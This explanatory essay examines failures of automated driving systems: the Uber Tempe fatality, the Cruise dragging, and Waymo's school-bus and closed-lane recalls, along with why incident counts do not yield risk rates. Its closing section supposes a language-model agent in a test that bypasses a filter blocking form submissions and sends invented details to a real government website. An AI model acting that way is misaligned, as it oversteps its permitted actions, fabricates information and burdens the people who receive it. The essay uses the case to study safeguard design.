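On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself along a dry, lit road in Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 miles per hour (72 km/h). It hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

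The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It continued to register an object there, but kept changing the object's label and predicted path.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between standing still and along the next lane |
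| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way |

The software predicted where an object would go partly from where it had been, but whenever it changed an object's label, it discarded the earlier positions. Without them it couldn't calculate a speed, so it usually predicted that the woman would stay where she was. If the new label lasted a moment longer, the software predicted that she would continue along the lane, as a vehicle or bicycle typically would. It never labelled her a pedestrian. A lasting pedestrian label might have helped, because the software could predict a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed, although it had no built-in expectation that people cross outside crosswalks.

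Uber had limited the software's braking to 7 m/s² and restricted how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. The woman was about 50 metres away when the laser scanner first labelled her a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before the impact. If the software had kept her positions from the previous three seconds and used them to predict her path, it could still have prevented the crash.

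The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. By design, it then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the danger and waited for the human operator to act, but it did not warn the operator. Uber had added this pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. By then it couldn't, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour (63 km/h).

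Removing the pause alone would have changed little. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before the impact, within Uber's limits, it would still have hit her at about 56 km/h, because the braking would still have been building up when it reached her. After the crash, Uber let the braking build up four times as fast. With this change and no pause, the car would have hit her at about 37 km/h.

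The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. It switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's path, assuming the car's sensors worked perfectly. The system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 miles per hour (16 km/h) in the other three.

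That left the operator as the only safeguard. Uber had put two employees in each test car until autumn 2017, when it cut this to one, which let it run more cars. On the night of the crash, the operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she spent about five of the last six seconds before impact looking down. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

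The situation was foreseeable. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber's training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for pedestrians, but its software did not account for people crossing outside crosswalks.

The unstable labels are the kind of poor response to an unusual input that worried Lewis and Denning, since a person pushing a bicycle at night doesn't fit either category well. But Uber could fix most of what followed without retraining a classifier. It changed the software to keep an object's past positions when the label changes and to account for pedestrians crossing the road. It also removed the pause and kept Volvo's braking switched on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.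 The result is encouraging, but the test was easy because Uber already knew the details of the crash.

### The dragging in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her about six metres underneath it at up to 7.7 miles per hour (12 km/h). She survived with serious injuries.

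In its federal recall filing the following month, Cruise attributed the second movement to its collision-detection software, which had registered a side impact and was programmed to respond by moving the car out of traffic. Exponent, an engineering firm hired to investigate the crash, found that a left-side camera had recorded the woman's legs. The software briefly detected them but did not correctly classify or track them.

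The Cruise car should not have moved at all with a person under it. Pulling over was a fallback meant to reduce danger, and it would have been reasonable after a minor scrape, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. But choosing it safely depended on perception that had just failed. A rule to stay still after every collision would have prevented the dragging without any further perception, though cars would then block a lane after every scrape. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that the car would have stayed still in this case.

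The filing estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven only about five million miles without a driver, so the estimate must have come mostly from modelling. Although the case shows clearly how the dragging happened, one event in five million miles, taken alone, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one in 0.9 million miles to one in 200 million.

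A table of crashes would count the whole event as one collision, started by a human driver. Cruise's early accounts to officials also left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24, partly because, it said, Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The omission matters for crash statistics too, because studies such as the one by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rely on operators' own descriptions.

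### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on.

Waymo explained the fault in a recall filing published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. In mid-September, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intended to do. Using these predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was blocking a school bus or other priority vehicle, and made the car drive on.

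Both parts had a sensible purpose, and the fault appeared only when they worked together. The prediction method was probably a neural network, although Waymo doesn't call it one in its filing. The planning software's priorities ranked getting out of the way above staying stopped for the bus. The update also changed behaviour in a situation it wasn't meant to affect.

The first known case occurred on September 22, within about a week of the rollout. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed a fix in all the affected cars between November 5 and 17. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. In December, it formally recalled 3,067 cars. They already had the new software, so they didn't need to go to a garage.

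The fix did not stop the violations. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports that Austin's school district counted 19 that school year, including five in November and another on December 1, two weeks after the last car received the fix. Waymo said its recent updates were enough and refused Texas authorities' request to suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The NTSB then began investigating a January 12, 2026, incident in Austin and similar ones there.

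On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query, covering 2,895 cars, into whether Waymo's recall had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymy Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin violation, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

The failures that continued after Waymo's software update are more informative than the earlier ones, because by mid-November 2025 Waymo knew about the situation, had recordings of it and believed it had found the cause. Either the update didn't work as Waymo intended, or the cars were also passing stopped school buses for another reason. For example, the software might fail to recognise a stop arm at an awkward angle, which a change in its priorities wouldn't fix. NHTSA has not yet said which explanation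 is right.

### Closed freeway lanes

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes Waymo cars driving into freeway construction zones. On April 11, 2026, one car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into a planned construction zone, and five more did so on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars detected and responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction.

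Waymo gave two causes, which could apply separately or together. The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and it sometimes prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards. Improving the detector alone would therefore not have been enough. Another Waymo recall that spring also involved an inadequate response to a detected hazard. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) explains that on faster roads a car might detect a lane that could be too flooded to cross and slow down, but not stop.

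Waymo stopped freeway rides again in May and recalled 3,871 cars in June. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made its remote staff better able to help a car that had entered one. Freeway service began to resume on June 25.

On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back all traffic on a San Francisco freeway, and an officer swerved in front of the Waymo to slow it down, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The recall documents list eight closed-lane events between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9, Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same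 Day*.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active work zones. Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets the same day but continued testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026).

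On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for manual traffic control. Some press reports put the number of recalled cars at nearly 3,000, but that figure comes from the school-bus query. Rivers cites 4,488 cars from the recall filings, apparently Waymo's whole driverless fleet. At the end of November, Waymo was keeping its taxis off freeways while it worked on a permanent remedy for the closed-lane problem.

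Waymo replied that the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries. Entering an empty closed lane is much less serious than hitting a worker, but 11 events without a collision rule out only a very high risk per event. If each event had independently carried a 10% chance of hitting someone, there would still have been about a 31% chance of no collisions. The events probably weren't independent, since several cars entered the same closure with much the same software, and this makes the evidence weaker.

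Waymo also pointed to its low rate of serious crashes. That rate comes from a comparison that leaves out freeways, so it isn't evidence about how the cars respond to closed freeway lanes. According to Potter, the company called the events "largely isolated incidents". Seven cars made the same kind of mistake in one region on one day, which suggests a shared weakness in the system, although the problem may affect only a tiny share of trips.

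### An officer out of view

The recall for manual traffic control followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car followed an officer's directions at an intersection before something temporarily blocked the officer from view. The recall concerns cars that don't stay stopped for hand signals, so the car presumably moved off when it could no longer detect the officer. Waymo finished updating its software on November 6, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

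People remember an instruction after the person who gave it disappears behind a lorry. Many commercial cars already store road signs in a similar way. An officer's stop signal is harder to handle because it eventually expires, and the car has to determine when. If the car waits too long, it blocks the intersection, and if it drops the signal too soon, it drives into traffic that the officer has just waved through. The public account doesn't establish whether the system failed to recognise the officer again or had a faulty rule for how long to obey. In either case, as in Tempe, the system responded to what it could currently detect and lost information it needed from a few seconds before.

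### Why the incidents don't add up to a rate

Waymo's filings describe 13 entries into freeway construction zones between April 11 and May 18, and 11 closed-lane events between October 1 and November 9. The periods are almost equally long, but Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring period, so the change in risk per mile can't be calculated without the number of freeway miles in each. If the cars drove four times as far in the autumn, the June fix may have cut the rate by almost 80%, but if they drove the same distance, the rate fell by about 15%, which could easily be chance.

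Even the mileage wouldn't be enough for a fair comparison. For construction zones, the comparison needs the number of closures the cars approached, and for school buses, the number of times a car met a stopped bus. People also pass stopped buses illegally, probably tens of millions of times a year in the United States, based on surveys of bus drivers. Waymo's safety board considered human rates before it decided on the December recall, but the filing doesn't include them. The 19 violations in Austin therefore can't show whether Waymo's cars were better or worse than the city's human drivers.

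The number of known incidents also depends on how they come to light, so a company with many isn't necessarily more dangerous than one with few. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the regulator opened its school-bus investigation after a media report of one incident. A viral video or a school bus with a camera can make one company's mistakes much more visible than another's. Waymo's cars also record their own driving, so its filings include events that a human driver would never have reported.

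A regulator can still act without knowing the incident rate. If workers are standing in a closed lane and the cars keep entering such lanes after a fix, the regulator has good reason to take the cars off freeways while someone finds out why. Waymo can make a strong case that its city taxis prevent many injuries, but it still has to solve this problem separately, because its cars can drive safely on city streets without driving through construction zones.

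### Tests with access to real websites

Software agents can also cause this kind of trouble. Suppose a company tests how well a language-model agent can research a question on the web, and relies on a filter to stop it from submitting forms. The agent can get the answer only through a form on a government website, so it bypasses the filter and submits the form with invented details.

If a model has live internet access during a test, a form it submits reaches whoever runs the website, even though the people running the test regard the task as an exercise. An official may then spend time on the invented request, and the company may not find out unless someone reads the agent's logs.

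In this example, the network itself works around the filter, which a better-trained model might not do. But people chose to give it access to real websites and to rely on a filter it can get around. Uber's test car similarly combined an unreliable component, a weak barrier and an operator who wasn't watching, although the consequences were far worse.

The company could cut off live internet access during tests. Like Waymo's withdrawal from freeways, this would prevent a repeat without requiring the company to correct the model first. It would also make the tests less realistic, since many customers will use the same models with internet access.
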